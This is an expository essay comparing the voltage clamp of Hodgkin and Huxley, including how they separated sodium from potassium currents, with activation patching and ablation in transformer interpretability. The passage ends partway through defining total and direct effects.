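# The voltage clamp as a model for isolating components of neural networks

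## The voltage clamp and its counterpart in a neural network

The voltage clamp is a laboratory technique for studying the electric currents that cross a cell's membrane. A feedback circuit holds the voltage across the membrane at a value the experimenter chooses and records the current needed to keep it there. Physiologists developed the method in the late 1940s on the giant nerve fibre, or axon, of the squid. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to work out how sodium and potassium ions produce the nerve impulse, and they shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1963.

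Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do something that looks much the same with artificial neural networks. To find out what one part of a network contributes to the output, they fix a value inside the network, let the rest of the computation run, and see what changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as taking a network apart and studying the parts in isolation. Researchers in the field already speak of "clamping", although apparently nobody has compared it with the physiologists' clamp in any detail. The comparison is worth making because the physiologists also had to study parts that act on one another and handled that difficulty unusually well, though the analogy fails in some respects.

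### The membrane equation

A cell membrane is a film of lipid a few nanometres thick. Lipid conducts electricity badly and the salt solutions on either side conduct it well, so the membrane acts as a capacitor: charge collects on its two faces, and the voltage across it is proportional to that charge. Ions cross mainly through channels, which are proteins that form pores in the film, and a given kind of channel passes mostly one kind of ion. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, did not yet know of channels as molecules, but the circuit they drew has survived. It has a capacitor in parallel with three resistances, one for sodium, one for potassium and one for a small leak of chloride and other ions. Adding up the charge gives

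$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -(I_{Na} + I_K + I_L) + I_{inj}$$

Here $V$ is the voltage inside the cell relative to the outside, $C$ is the capacitance of the membrane, and $I_{inj}$ is any current that an experimenter sends into the cell. The three terms in the bracket are the currents that ions carry outward. (The 1952 papers use the opposite signs for voltage and current.) Each ionic current is a conductance multiplied by a driving voltage. For sodium,

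$$I_{Na} = g_{Na}\,(V - E_{Na})$$

The conductance $g_{Na}$ expresses how easily sodium crosses the membrane. $E_{Na}$ is the voltage at which there is no net flow of sodium, because the electrical force offsets the difference in concentration across the membrane. Brown, in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, puts the resting voltage of the squid axon near −65 millivolts and $E_{Na}$ near +40 millivolts. At rest, a driving voltage of about 105 millivolts therefore pushes sodium inward, and sodium stays mostly outside only because $g_{Na}$ is very small.

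Hodgkin and Huxley could treat the capacitance, the leak conductance and the equilibrium voltages as constants, but the sodium and potassium conductances, $g_{Na}$ and $g_K$, change with time and steeply with the voltage $V$, which complicates experiments. A depolarisation (a shift of the inside towards positive) of only 4 millivolts can multiply the sodium conductance by $e$, about 2.7. A depolarisation of 5 to 6 millivolts can do the same to the potassium conductance.

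In the membrane equation, this creates a feedback loop. A small depolarisation raises $g_{Na}$, sodium flows in and depolarises the membrane further, and $g_{Na}$ rises again. The voltage stops rising because the driving voltage shrinks as $V$ nears $E_{Na}$, because the sodium conductance decays after a short time even if the voltage stays high, and because the slower potassium conductance lets positive charge out. The result is the nerve impulse, or action potential.

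In the stimulation experiments Brown describes, depolarisations of less than 12 to 15 millivolts died away. Larger ones always made the axon fire, and the action potential had the same shape and peak however strong the shock was. A stronger shock only made it start sooner. Because of the loop, nobody can use such a record to work out the properties of the sodium channels at a particular voltage, such as −20 millivolts. The axon passes through that voltage in a fraction of a millisecond on the way up and again on the way down, with the conductances in a different state each time, and the electrodes pick up only the net effect.

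### How the feedback circuit works

The voltage clamp cuts this loop at $V$. Henley (2021), in *Voltage Clamp*, goes through the cycle for an axon that rests at −65 millivolts and that the experimenter wants at 0:

1. One electrode inside the axon and one in the surrounding solution measure the voltage, −65 millivolts.
2. The amplifier compares it with the command voltage, which is the value the experimenter has set. The axon is 65 millivolts too negative.
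3. The amplifier drives positive current into the axon through another electrode until the difference has all but gone.
4. The cycle repeats for as long as the experiment lasts, and the apparatus records the injected current throughout.

At 0 millivolts the sodium channels open and sodium flows in. In an unclamped axon, this would raise the voltage. Under the clamp, the amplifier removes as much positive charge as the sodium brings in, so the voltage stays constant. A little later the potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the amplifier supplies positive charge to replace it. The channels still behave as they would at that voltage, but they can no longer change it. The injected current is therefore equal in size and opposite in direction to the ionic current at each moment.

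It is a slightly imperfect copy. In its simplest form the amplifier follows the rule $I_{inj} = \gamma\,(V_{cmd} - V)$, where $V_{cmd}$ is the command voltage and $\gamma$ is the gain, the amount of current the amplifier delivers per volt of error. Once the voltage has settled, $dV/dt$ is zero, the injected current has to equal the ionic total, and therefore

$$V_{cmd} - V = \frac{I_{Na} + I_K + I_L}{\gamma}$$

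Some error always remains, but a higher gain makes it smaller. *System identification of biophysical neuronal models* (2020) reports the same behaviour for biological neurons under a clamp. *Feedback Identification of conductance-based models* (2020) considers the limit of very high gain, where the amplifier's current equals the output of the membrane's internal dynamics, driven by the held voltage. The amplifier that Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz used in *Measurement of Current-Voltage Relations in the Membrane of the Giant Axon* (1952) had a steady-state gain of about 1 ampere per volt, so countering a milliampere of ionic current left an error of roughly a millivolt. Their recorded voltage followed the command to within 1 or 2 per cent, with a delay of about a microsecond.

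A constant voltage also takes the capacitor out of the measurement. In a free axon part of the current is always charging or discharging the membrane, because the term $C\,dV/dt$ is there whenever the voltage moves. A clamp that steps the voltage by $\Delta V$ still has to deliver the charge $C\,\Delta V$, but it delivers it in one surge at the start. Brown works through a surge from the 1952 records: about 35 nanocoulombs per square centimetre for a displacement of 40 millivolts, finished within 60 microseconds, which makes the capacitance about 0.9 microfarads per square centimetre. The ionic currents take milliseconds to run their course. After the surge the left side of the membrane equation is zero, and what remains is

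$$I_{inj} = I_{Na} + I_K + I_L$$

Hodgkin and colleagues call this the most obvious reason for using feedback at all.

The team also had to prevent current from flowing along the inside of the axon, which happens in a free axon because the voltage differs from place to place. They wound two silver wires, each 20 micrometres thick, around a fine glass capillary and pushed it 20 to 30 millimetres down the axis of an axon less than a millimetre wide. The bare metal kept the inside at nearly one voltage along its length, though later workers found conditions in which such a wire fails to do so. Partitions outside the axon let the team collect current from the middle stretch alone. This current was the sum of the currents carried by different ions, which the team separated through further experiments with less sodium in the sea water.

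### From Chicago to Plymouth

During the Second World War, Kenneth Cole, an American physicist who had moved into physiology, and Hodgkin in England both saw that it would be useful to control the voltage and record the current. Huxley (1996), in *Kenneth Stewart Cole*, writes that squid work had to wait until the war ended, and that in 1941 Cole suggested to a colleague, J. H. Bartlett, that he use an iron wire in strong acid instead. A short burst of chemical activity can travel along such a wire, much as an impulse travels along a nerve. Bartlett gave the idea its first trial by stepping the voltage on a piece of iron and recording the current.

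After the war George Marmont, who worked in Cole's institute at the University of Chicago, built a long internal electrode for the squid axon and used a feedback circuit to control the current it delivered. At Cole's suggestion he added a second mode, in which the circuit controlled the voltage. The first experiments took place in the summer of 1947. People soon called the second mode the "voltage clamp", a name Cole disliked.

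Marmont preferred to hold the current. After a stimulus, he would clamp the membrane current at zero and let the voltage vary, which produced an action potential much like an ordinary one. The few records taken with the voltage held instead were far more informative. They showed no all-or-none jump. Over a certain range of voltages, an inward current rose and fell smoothly, and Huxley thinks it would clearly have set off an action potential if the feedback had not prevented it. The axon and the apparatus were the same in both cases, so how much the experiments revealed depended on which variable was held.

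Hodgkin saw the equipment in the spring of 1948 and built his own version. It used one internal wire to sense the voltage and another to carry the current, because a single wire doing both jobs polarises and distorts the record. He, Huxley and Bernard Katz used it in the summers of 1948 and 1949 and published in 1952, crediting the method to Cole and Marmont. Accounts differ on how to divide the credit between those two. Brown names Marmont as the inventor of the amplifier, and *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* says Marmont set out to build the clamp. Huxley, however, credits Cole with the decisive idea of controlling the voltage.

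### What a transformer contains

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running sum at each token's position to which every component adds its output and from which later components read. The components come in layers. In each layer a set of attention heads brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what has collected at each position. If $x$ is the stream, $a_h$ the output of head $h$ and $m$ the output of the MLP, one layer of the usual design computes

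$$x' = x + \sum_h a_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + m(x')$$

After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes on the way to the logits.

Because each head's output is added to $x$, $x$ itself carries on past a head whatever a researcher does to that head. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every component therefore has a bypass, meaning all the routes from input to output that do not go through it. An attention head's bypass includes the other heads in its layer.

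Engineers designed heads and MLP layers as parts, but the network's learned computation may not divide along the same lines. Sharkey and colleagues argue that it does not. Single neurons respond to several kinds of input, and so do attention heads. Many researchers now also use a second, smaller network to find learned features, which are directions in the first network's activations that are easier to interpret. The physiologists could separate their components more easily because sodium and potassium are different elements, and sea water is easy to make without sodium.

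### Clamping an activation

Clamping an activation means replacing it during a run with a chosen value, regardless of what the network would have computed there. When the value comes from another run, the procedure is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and begin a statement about a landmark's location, so they differ in little but the landmark. If a researcher wants to explain why the model answers "Rome" to the first prompt, that prompt gives the clean run and the Louvre prompt gives the corrupted run.

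The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation, such as the output of a particular MLP layer, replaced by the saved Louvre value. Every later component computes from the altered stream. The researcher then compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", commonly by taking the logit difference. The patched run's logit difference tends to fall between those of the two ordinary runs. Repeating the patch for each MLP layer shows where in the network the landmark's identity affects the answer.

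Putting a corrupted value into the clean run, as here, is called noising, and putting a clean value into the corrupted run is called denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda read noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it, and they warn that the two can give very different answers. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising is the current default for measuring a component's importance.

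Ablation is a broader term for any clamp meant to remove a component's contribution. The clamp may set the component to zero, to its average over a set of texts, or to its value on another input, so noising is a kind of ablation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers noising, denoising and, for cases with no matched pair of inputs, zero ablation.

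An experimenter can also choose the clamped value instead of taking it from a run of the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment on sentences in which a noun can at first be read as either the object of the preceding verb or the subject of a new clause. At that noun, the experimenters set features that detect subjects to 2.0, clamped features that detect objects to 0, and adjusted a third group that marks the ends of clauses. This reversed the model's usual preference between the two readings, while clamping the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. Of the network experiments described here, this one is closest in style to the physiologists' clamp because the experimenters set the level by hand.

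### Where the two procedures match and where they part

| | Voltage clamp | Clamp in a network |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter holds | Voltage across the membrane | An activation, usually the output of one component |
| At what value | The command voltage | A value from another run, zero, an average, or a number set by hand |
| By what means | Feedback current, with a small error | Overwriting in software, exactly |
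| Readout | The current needed to hold the voltage | The change in the output, often a logit difference |
| Parts to tell apart | Sodium, potassium and leak currents | Heads, MLP layers, neurons, features |
| What the parts act on in common | Membrane voltage | Residual stream |

In the axon, the sodium and potassium channels affect one another through the membrane potential $V$, which the experimenter holds fixed during a voltage clamp. Hodgkin and Huxley had good evidence for this. At a fixed depolarisation, the sodium current followed the same time course whatever the total current through the membrane, and the time course still looked the same when they lowered the sodium outside far enough that sodium flowed out instead of in. With $V$ fixed, each kind of channel therefore responds to the command voltage as if the other were absent, and the clamp measures that response.

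Researchers studying neural networks usually do the reverse. They hold the component fixed, let the shared stream change from that point on, and measure the final output. The equivalent in a squid would be to force the sodium current to a chosen value, let the voltage vary, and record whether the muscle twitched.

A closer counterpart would hold the stream fixed and read what each component adds to it. Researchers do patch the whole stream at a given layer and position, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend as a coarse first step, but they again measure the model's output. Holding the stream just to read the components would add little, since software can record every head's output, and the stream that went into it, in an ordinary run. Cole and Hodgkin needed a clamp because they could not otherwise set the voltage or hold it steady. An interpretability researcher can see every activation,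 but clamps because seeing an activation does not reveal whether it matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in both brains and networks, an internal state can contain information that an outside observer can decode but that the system does not use to produce its behaviour.

The two systems also differ in feedback. In a membrane, current changes voltage, voltage changes conductance, and conductance changes current. A forward pass, one run of a transformer from input to logits, has no such loop. Layer 10 can affect layer 11 but not layer 9, and in a language model a later position in the text cannot affect an earlier one. A network clamp therefore does not need to break a feedback loop, and it leaves everything before the clamped component unchanged.

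Feedback appears only when the model generates text. Each new token is added to the input for the next pass, so a patch that changes one token changes the input to every later pass. Reading the logits for a single next token, as in the Colosseum example, avoids this feedback, but later components still react to the altered stream within the same pass. A researcher can let them react or hold them at their original outputs too, and the two choices measure different effects.

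There was a fair argument that measurements from a clamped axon would carry over to an unclamped one. If the conductances depend only on voltage and time, then rules found at constant voltage should still apply when the voltage changes. Hodgkin and Huxley checked part of this directly. The ionic currents they measured at constant voltage resembled those they calculated from $C\,dV/dt$ in a membrane with a free voltage and no net current. Even so, Brown asks students to consider how artificial it is to hold a whole length of axon at one voltage, when the voltage in a real impulse varies over time and along the axon.

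There is no ready-made argument of this kind for a transformer. A head's effect on the answer can depend on what else is in the residual stream, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising measure includes this dependence. Hu and colleagues make the more general point that a change after an intervention reflects both the component and the rest of the system's response to the manipulation. If the logit difference falls by two when a researcher patches one head, that result describes the network with the head patched, and applying it to the unclamped network requires a further argument.

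## How Hodgkin and Huxley separated the sodium and potassium currents

After a step to about 0 millivolts, the total current recorded by a voltage clamp runs first inward and then outward. Sodium carries the inward current and potassium the outward current, but the potassium current begins to grow before the sodium current has finished. For much of the record, the amplifier is therefore balancing the difference between two opposing currents, and a total of zero may mean that two large currents cancel. The textbook chapter *Propagated Signaling* calls finding the separate time courses of the two currents the most difficult task in analysing voltage-clamp experiments.

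Separating the two currents requires a second manipulation that changes one ion's current but not the other's. The clamp makes this possible because, while it holds the voltage fixed, the potassium channels should not react to a change in the sodium current.

### Replacing sodium with choline

For this second manipulation, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *Currents carried by sodium and potassium ions through the membrane*, used choline, a positive ion that does not pass through the sodium pathway. Earlier work had shown that a squid axon in a choline solution cannot fire but keeps its resting voltage. They depolarised an axon by 65 millivolts in ordinary sea water, then in sea water with choline in place of all its sodium, and then in ordinary sea water again.

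In the choline solution, the inward current disappeared and an early hump of outward current took its place. The late outward current kept its general form but levelled off 15 to 20 per cent lower. The inward current returned when sea water replaced the choline solution. It was slightly smaller than at first, but it declines by about as much in an axon left in sea water for the same length of time.

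The hump is more informative than the disappearance because it shows that the early current reversed, as a sodium current should. If choline had merely blocked the path that carries this current, the current would have dropped to zero. Sea water contains 5 to 10 times as much sodium as the inside of the axon, so sodium normally flows in when the membrane lets it through. With no sodium outside, it can only flow out. The current reversed at depolarisations from 28 to 84 millivolts. At 14 millivolts the hump was too small to see. At 112 millivolts the early current ran outward even in sea water, because the inside was positive enough to push sodium out against the difference in concentration. Removing the outside sodium made this outward current larger.

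(The algebra below follows the 1952 paper in counting inward current as positive, but gives voltages in the modern sense.)

### Testing the sodium hypothesis with numbers

If sodium carries the early current, that current should reverse at the sodium potential, the $E_{Na}$ of the membrane equation, and diluting the sodium outside should move the reversal by a predictable amount. The Nernst equation relates $E_{Na}$ to the concentrations:

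$$E_{Na} = \frac{RT}{F}\,\ln\frac{[Na]_o}{[Na]_i}$$

Here $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ the absolute temperature, $F$ the charge on a mole of ions, and the brackets stand for the concentrations outside and inside. Nobody knew the inside concentration of a given axon with any precision. Comparing two outside solutions removes it:

$$E_{Na} - E'_{Na} = \frac{RT}{F}\,\ln\frac{[Na]_o}{[Na]'_o}$$

The prime marks the low-sodium solution. Every term on the right is either a physical constant or a value the experimenter sets, so the prediction has no free parameters.

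To locate the reversal, Hodgkin and Huxley looked for the voltage step at which the ionic current started out flat, with neither an inward rise nor an outward hump. They usually took records at steps 7 millivolts apart and interpolated to the nearest half millivolt. They corrected for the resting voltage, which was 3 or 4 millivolts more negative in the weak solutions. They also corrected for the sodium that an axon slowly gains as it sits, which lowers $E_{Na}$. To do this, they measured in one solution, then in the other, then in the first again, and compared the middle value with the average of the outer two.

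| Axon | Sodium outside, relative to sea water | Observed shift (mV) | Predicted shift (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 20 | 30% | 30 | 28.9 |
| No. 20 | 10% | 55 | 55.3 |
| No. 21 | 10% | 56 | 55.6 |
| No. 21 | 10% | 54 | 55.6 |

These were only four experiments on two axons, but the largest error was 1.6 millivolts in about 55. A current carried by any other ion would probably not follow the sodium concentration this closely. The absolute value of the sodium potential was also about right. It required 60 to 70 millimoles of sodium per kilogram of water inside the axon, and chemical analyses had found about 50 in freshly dissected axons and about 100 in axons kept for two or three hours.

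The evidence that potassium carried the late current was weaker. An outward current draws on the ions inside the axon, so changing the potassium outside hardly affects it, and the team had no easy counterpart to the choline experiment. They argued that the late current was probably the one that ends the nerve impulse, for which there was already evidence of potassium leaving the axon, and they cited unpublished measurements with radioactive tracers in cuttlefish axons. According to Brown, Hodgkin thought the tracer work more convincing than their own electrical records. *Ionic Basis of Resting and Action Potentials* describes a counterpart to the choline experiment in a frog nerve fibre. Potassium chloride replaced the sodium chloride around the fibre, so that there was about as much potassium outside as inside. At −30 millivolts the late current then ran inward, as a potassium current should.

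### Two solutions, two equations

Knowing which ions carry the current is not the same as knowing how much each carries at a given moment. Let $I$ be the ionic current in sea water and $I'$ the ionic current in a low-sodium solution at the same membrane voltage. Each is the sum of a sodium part and a potassium part, so at every instant there are four unknowns and two measurements. Hodgkin and Huxley closed the gap with three assumptions:

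1. The potassium current is the same in both solutions throughout the step.
2. The sodium current has the same time course in both. Its size may change, and even its direction, but the second curve is the first multiplied by a constant $k$.
3. The potassium current stays flat at the start, for about a third of the time the sodium current takes to reach its peak.

The first two assumptions turn the measurements into a pair of equations with two unknown currents:

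$$I = I_{Na} + I_K, \qquad I' = k\,I_{Na} + I_K$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the potassium current and leaves $I - I' = (1-k)\,I_{Na}$. Dividing by $1-k$ gives the sodium current, and taking that away from $I$ gives the potassium current:

$$I_{Na} = \frac{I - I'}{1-k}, \qquad I_K = \frac{I' - kI}{1-k}$$

Hodgkin and Huxley used the third assumption to find $k$. As long as the potassium current is constant, any change in $I$ comes from sodium alone, and the matching change in $I'$ is $k$ times as large. So they plotted $I'$ against $I$ from the beginning of the step and took the initial slope as $k$. Brown paraphrases this assumption as the potassium current not having appeared yet, which is stronger than the algebra requires. A steady current at the start does not change the slope. It is included in $I_K$, and the published potassium curves do contain a small constant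 current carried by other ions.

Brown objects that textbooks often simplify the whole procedure to subtracting one record from the other. The difference $I - I'$ has the same shape as the sodium current, but its size is multiplied by $1-k$. In pure choline, the sodium current reverses direction, so $k$ is negative and the difference overstates the current. Another practical problem was that choline sea water has about 23 per cent more electrical resistance than ordinary sea water, so the same recorded deflection represented a smaller current. The potassium curves in the 1952 paper come from mixtures with 30 and 10 per cent of the normal sodium.

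For each axon, the team took a series of records in one solution, a second series in the other, and a third back in the first. They projected every record onto a grid and read off the current point by point. They then subtracted the surge of current that charges the membrane, averaged the first and third series to allow for the axon's decline, and interpolated between steps to compare the two solutions at the same true voltage. For example, a step of 56 millivolts in sea water corresponded to one of 60 millivolts in the 10 per cent solution, where the axon rested 4 millivolts lower.

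### A worked example, and a broken assumption

Some round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that at some instant the sodium current is 1.5 milliamperes per square centimetre inward, the potassium current is 0.5 outward, and $k$ is 0.2. The clamp then records

$$I = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1.0, \qquad I' = 0.2 \times 1.5 - 0.5 = -0.2$$

From these two totals and $k$ the formulas recover both currents:

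$$I_{Na} = \frac{1.0 + 0.2}{0.8} = 1.5, \qquad I_K = \frac{-0.2 - 0.2}{0.8} = -0.5$$

Now suppose the first assumption fails, and the potassium current falls to −0.4 in the low-sodium solution. The sea-water total is still 1.0, but $I'$ becomes −0.1, and the formulas return

$$I_{Na} = \frac{1.0 + 0.1}{0.8} = 1.375, \qquad I_K = \frac{-0.1 - 0.2}{0.8} = -0.375$$

The true potassium current in sea water is still −0.5. A 20 per cent change in the potassium current between the solutions has caused a 25 per cent error in $I_K$ and an error of about 8 per cent in $I_{Na}$. In general, if the potassium current changes by $\delta$ between the solutions, both estimates are off by $\delta/(1-k)$, in opposite directions. This error grows as $k$ approaches 1. With $k$ at 0.5, the same change would cause a 40 per cent error in $I_K$, and with $k$ at 1 the currents cannot be separated, because the two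 solutions give the same record. A drastic change of solution therefore reduces the error, though it is also more likely to disturb something else.

The wrong values necessarily still add up to the measured total (1.375 − 0.375 = 1.0), because the method calculates the potassium current by subtracting the sodium current from $I$. Checking the sum therefore cannot reveal the mistake.

The same problem arises in neural networks. Suppose ablating an attention head reduces the logit difference from 5 to 3, and a researcher attributes 2 to the head and 3 to the rest of the network. These numbers would sum to 5 even if the split were wrong. The split is right only if the rest of the network contributes the same amount with or without the head, which is the equivalent of the first 1952 assumption. Hodgkin and Huxley had reason to believe their assumption because they held the voltage fixed, but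 an ordinary ablation has no comparable control.

### How well the assumptions held

The first two assumptions were the simplest available and did not conflict with any of Hodgkin and Huxley's results, and the records near the sodium potential strongly suggested the third. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that any further justification could "only come from the consistency of the results".

The sodium potential provided one such check. No net sodium current flows at that voltage in sea water, so the clamp records the potassium current directly and the formulas have no sodium current to remove. If the second assumption were false, the formulas would leave some sodium current behind at every other voltage, and the potassium curves there would probably look different from the one at the sodium potential. The curves had the same general shape at all strengths of depolarization. Hodgkin and Huxley called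 this a check "to some extent", which seems fair because it would reveal a gross difference in the time course of the sodium current but perhaps not a slight one.

Dividing each current by its driving voltage gave the conductance for that ion. The sodium current reverses at the sodium potential, but the sodium conductance showed no marked change as the voltage passed that point. The sodium conductance rose quickly to a peak and then declined, while the potassium conductance rose more slowly along an S-shaped curve and stayed high. In fresh axons, both reached about 30 to 35 millisiemens per square centimetre. Hodgkin and Huxley later used these conductance curves, rather than the raw currents, to reconstruct the action potential.

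The first assumption caused visible errors. The late outward current was some 10 to 20 per cent smaller in the low-sodium solutions, as it had been in pure choline, and correcting for the shift in resting voltage usually removed only part of the gap. If, late in a step, the sodium current is 0.1 inward and the potassium current is 2.0 outward in sea water but only 1.8 in the low-sodium solution, with $k$ still 0.2, then $I$ is −1.9 and $I'$ is −1.78. The formula then gives a sodium current of −0.15, which is outward although the true current is inward. This happened in one of the paper's examples, a depolarisation of 84 millivolts, where the derived sodium current changed direction 2 milliseconds into the step for no physical reason. Hodgkin and Huxley called this clearly inconsistent and warned that their estimates of sodium current at longer times were "quite unreliable".

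Hodgkin and Huxley suspected that the apparatus caused the discrepancy. In these experiments the feedback did not compensate for the voltage lost in the resistance between the electrodes and the membrane, and this loss was probably greater in the low-sodium solutions. Large outward currents also tended to sag during a long step, an effect they called "polarization", and this too seemed stronger with less sodium. They could not quantify either effect, but the two together might have explained the whole discrepancy, so they provisionally assumed that choline had no direct effect on the potassium current.

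If errors of this kind could make the sodium current appear to reverse, a larger error might have produced all of its apparent decline after the peak. In a preliminary account of 1949, the team had assumed that the sodium current did not decline. A record that could be read without separating the currents helped to change their minds. They had depolarised an axon in choline sea water by 84 millivolts at 20 °C, and the total outward current rose to a maximum at about 0.2 milliseconds, fell, and then rose again to its plateau. The first maximum must be sodium leaving the axon, and the total can dip afterwards only if the sodium current falls, unless the potassium current itself has two maxima. Such clear records were rare, probably because the sodium current was usually smaller relative to the potassium current. Improvements in technique and other kinds of experiment also supported a real decline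 in the sodium current.

The solution change also affected the sodium system, though the method could absorb this. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out what $k$ ought to be if each ion crosses the membrane independently of the others. On that supposition the inward flow is proportional to the sodium outside, while the outward flow does not depend on it. At a fixed voltage $V$ the ratio of inward to outward flow in sea water is $e^u$, where $u = F(E_{Na}-V)/RT$. If the test solution has a fraction $r$ of the normal sodium, then

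$$k = \frac{r\,e^{u} - 1}{e^{u} - 1}$$

The peak sodium currents followed this curve over the whole range of voltages, but they were too large by a constant factor in each solution: 1.20 in 30 per cent sodium, 1.33 in 10 per cent and 1.60 in choline. The axons rested at a more negative voltage in the weak solutions, and an axon that starts from a more negative voltage gives a larger sodium current when depolarised. The axon used for the choline comparison had also deteriorated, which makes the effect stronger. The separation was still valid because the team had measured $k$ from the records instead of taking it from the theory, so $k$ included any change in the size of the current, though it could not have accounted for a change in the time course.

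### Separation with drugs

In the 1960s physiologists found substances that block one kind of channel without otherwise changing the solution. Tetrodotoxin, the poison of the puffer fish, blocks sodium channels. Narahashi, Moore and Scott (1964), in *Tetrodotoxin Blockage of Sodium Conductance Increase in Lobster Giant Axons*, applied it to voltage-clamped lobster axons at 5 to 100 nanograms per millilitre. The axons stopped firing but kept their resting voltage. Depolarisation now produced almost no rise in sodium conductance, but the delayed rise in potassium conductance was unchanged. Washing out the poison could partly or completely restore the axon.

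Tetraethylammonium (TEA), a positive ion, blocks the potassium current. Hille (1967), in *The Selective Inhibition of Delayed Potassium Currents in Nerve by Tetraethylammonium Ion*, studied its effect at the nodes of frog nerve fibres, the gaps in their insulating sheath where the membrane is exposed. Enough TEA abolished the delayed potassium current without affecting the sodium current or the leak. At low doses a small potassium current remained, with its normal time course. TEA also did not compete with tetrodotoxin or other agents that act on the sodium current. Hille concluded that the sodium, potassium and leak pathways are chemically independent, probably because they occupy different sites on the membrane.

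A complete block makes the 1952 algebra almost trivial. Tetrodotoxin reduces the sodium current to zero, so $k$ is zero, and the current left after subtracting the surge and the leak is the potassium current. With TEA, the current left is the sodium current. *Ionic Basis of Resting and Action Potentials* includes records of this kind from frog nodes stepped to nine or ten voltages. Only the slow outward currents remain in 300 nanomolar tetrodotoxin, and only the early transient ones remain in 6 millimolar TEA. In the giant axon of *Myxicola*, a marine worm, tetrodotoxin likewise removed the early current but not the current that remained after about 25 milliseconds.

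Experiments with the drugs confirmed the main result, that there are two currents with different time courses and different pathways, without relying on the three assumptions. TEA was particularly useful for the later part of a step, where the 1952 estimates were least accurate, because it removes the large potassium current that had obscured the sodium current there. The two drugs together also allow a test that the solution change did not. The current that remains in tetrodotoxin and the current that remains in TEA are measured separately, so their sum is not guaranteed to equal the original total. If it does, neither drug has appreciably affected the current it was meant to leave intact.

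The lobster result also bears on the first assumption. The potassium conductance rose as usual when almost no sodium current was flowing, so it is less likely that the late current was smaller in 1952 because the potassium channels depended on sodium current. This evidence is not conclusive, because tetrodotoxin leaves the sodium ions in the bath, whereas Hodgkin and Huxley replaced them with choline and used squid axons. In some other cells, potassium channels respond to sodium or calcium inside the cell, so blocking an inward current can change the potassium current even when the clamp holds the voltage constant.

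## Choosing what to hold fixed in a network

Hodgkin and Huxley separated the sodium and potassium currents by assuming that the potassium current stayed the same when they removed the sodium, but they could not enforce this. In a neural network, a researcher can enforce the corresponding assumption by clamping one component and holding the others at their previous values. This is easy in software, but it changes what the experiment measures. The researcher has to choose what to hold fixed as well as which component to study, and different choices of what to hold can give different results for the same component.

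### A network with two components

Suppose a network has two components. Component A writes 2 to the residual stream. Component B reads the stream's value, $s$, and writes $\max(0,\,3-s)$. The output is the sum of what they write. In an ordinary run, $s$ is 2, so B writes 1 and the output is 3.

The closest counterpart to the voltage clamp is to hold what B reads fixed and record what B writes. With $s$ held at 0, 1, 2 and 3, B writes 3, 2, 1 and 0. A physiologist would plot such results as a current-voltage curve, with one current for each command voltage. An ordinary run gives only one point on B's curve. It is also important to record B itself rather than the network's output. If the researcher held the whole stream at these four values, the output would be 3 every time, because B adds the difference between 3 and the held value.

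Alternatively, the researcher can clamp A to 0 and let B react. The stream falls to 0, B writes 3, and the output is still 3, so the total effect of A is 0. But if the researcher also holds B at its original 1, the output falls to 1, so the direct effect of A is 2.

| Held | Free to react | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B reads, at 0, 1, 2, 3 | B | How does B respond to the stream? | B writes 3, 2, 1, 0 |
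| A, at 0 | B | How much output does the network lose without A? | 3 stays 3: total effect 0 |
| A, at 0, and B, at 1 | Nothing | How much of this output comes straight from A? | 3 becomes 1: direct effect 2 |

A's "contribution" is therefore 2 if it means the value A writes or A's direct effect on the output, and 0 if it means the total effect of removing A. A researcher who measured only total effects could not distinguish A from a component that always writes 0, and one who measured only direct effects would wrongly expect the output to fall to 1 when A is removed.

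B's response curve is more informative than either effect, because with the curve and the value A writes, we can calculate both effects and also predict the results of clamps that nobody has tried. For instance, if A wrote 5, B would write 0 and the output would be 5. Hodgkin and Huxley similarly used their clamp to measure how each conductance responds to a held voltage, then calculated what an unclamped membrane would do.

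The difficulty in a real network is the number of dimensions. Membrane voltage is a single number, and the 1952 team could cover its range in steps of a few millivolts. In GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, the residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, and nobody can test all their combinations. Researchers therefore mostly measure total or direct effects on chosen inputs.

A response curve also doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the component's output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow the neuroscience terms "receptive field" for what a unit responds to and "projective field" for its effect on the network's output. A unit's contribution depends on both. They point out that a highly active unit in an image classifier may lower the score of the class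 being examined.

### Total and direct effects in a transformer

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the two effects for language models. Let $Z$ be the component under study, $M$ all the other components, $u$ the prompt and $Y$ the output. The notation $\mathrm{do}(Z=z')$ means clamping $Z$ to the value $z'$, and $m(u)$ stands for the values that the other components take in an ordinary run on $u$. Then

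$$TE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

$$DE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

These formulas give the change in the output, so the direct effect of removing A from the toy network is −2. (The table gives the size of the drop.)

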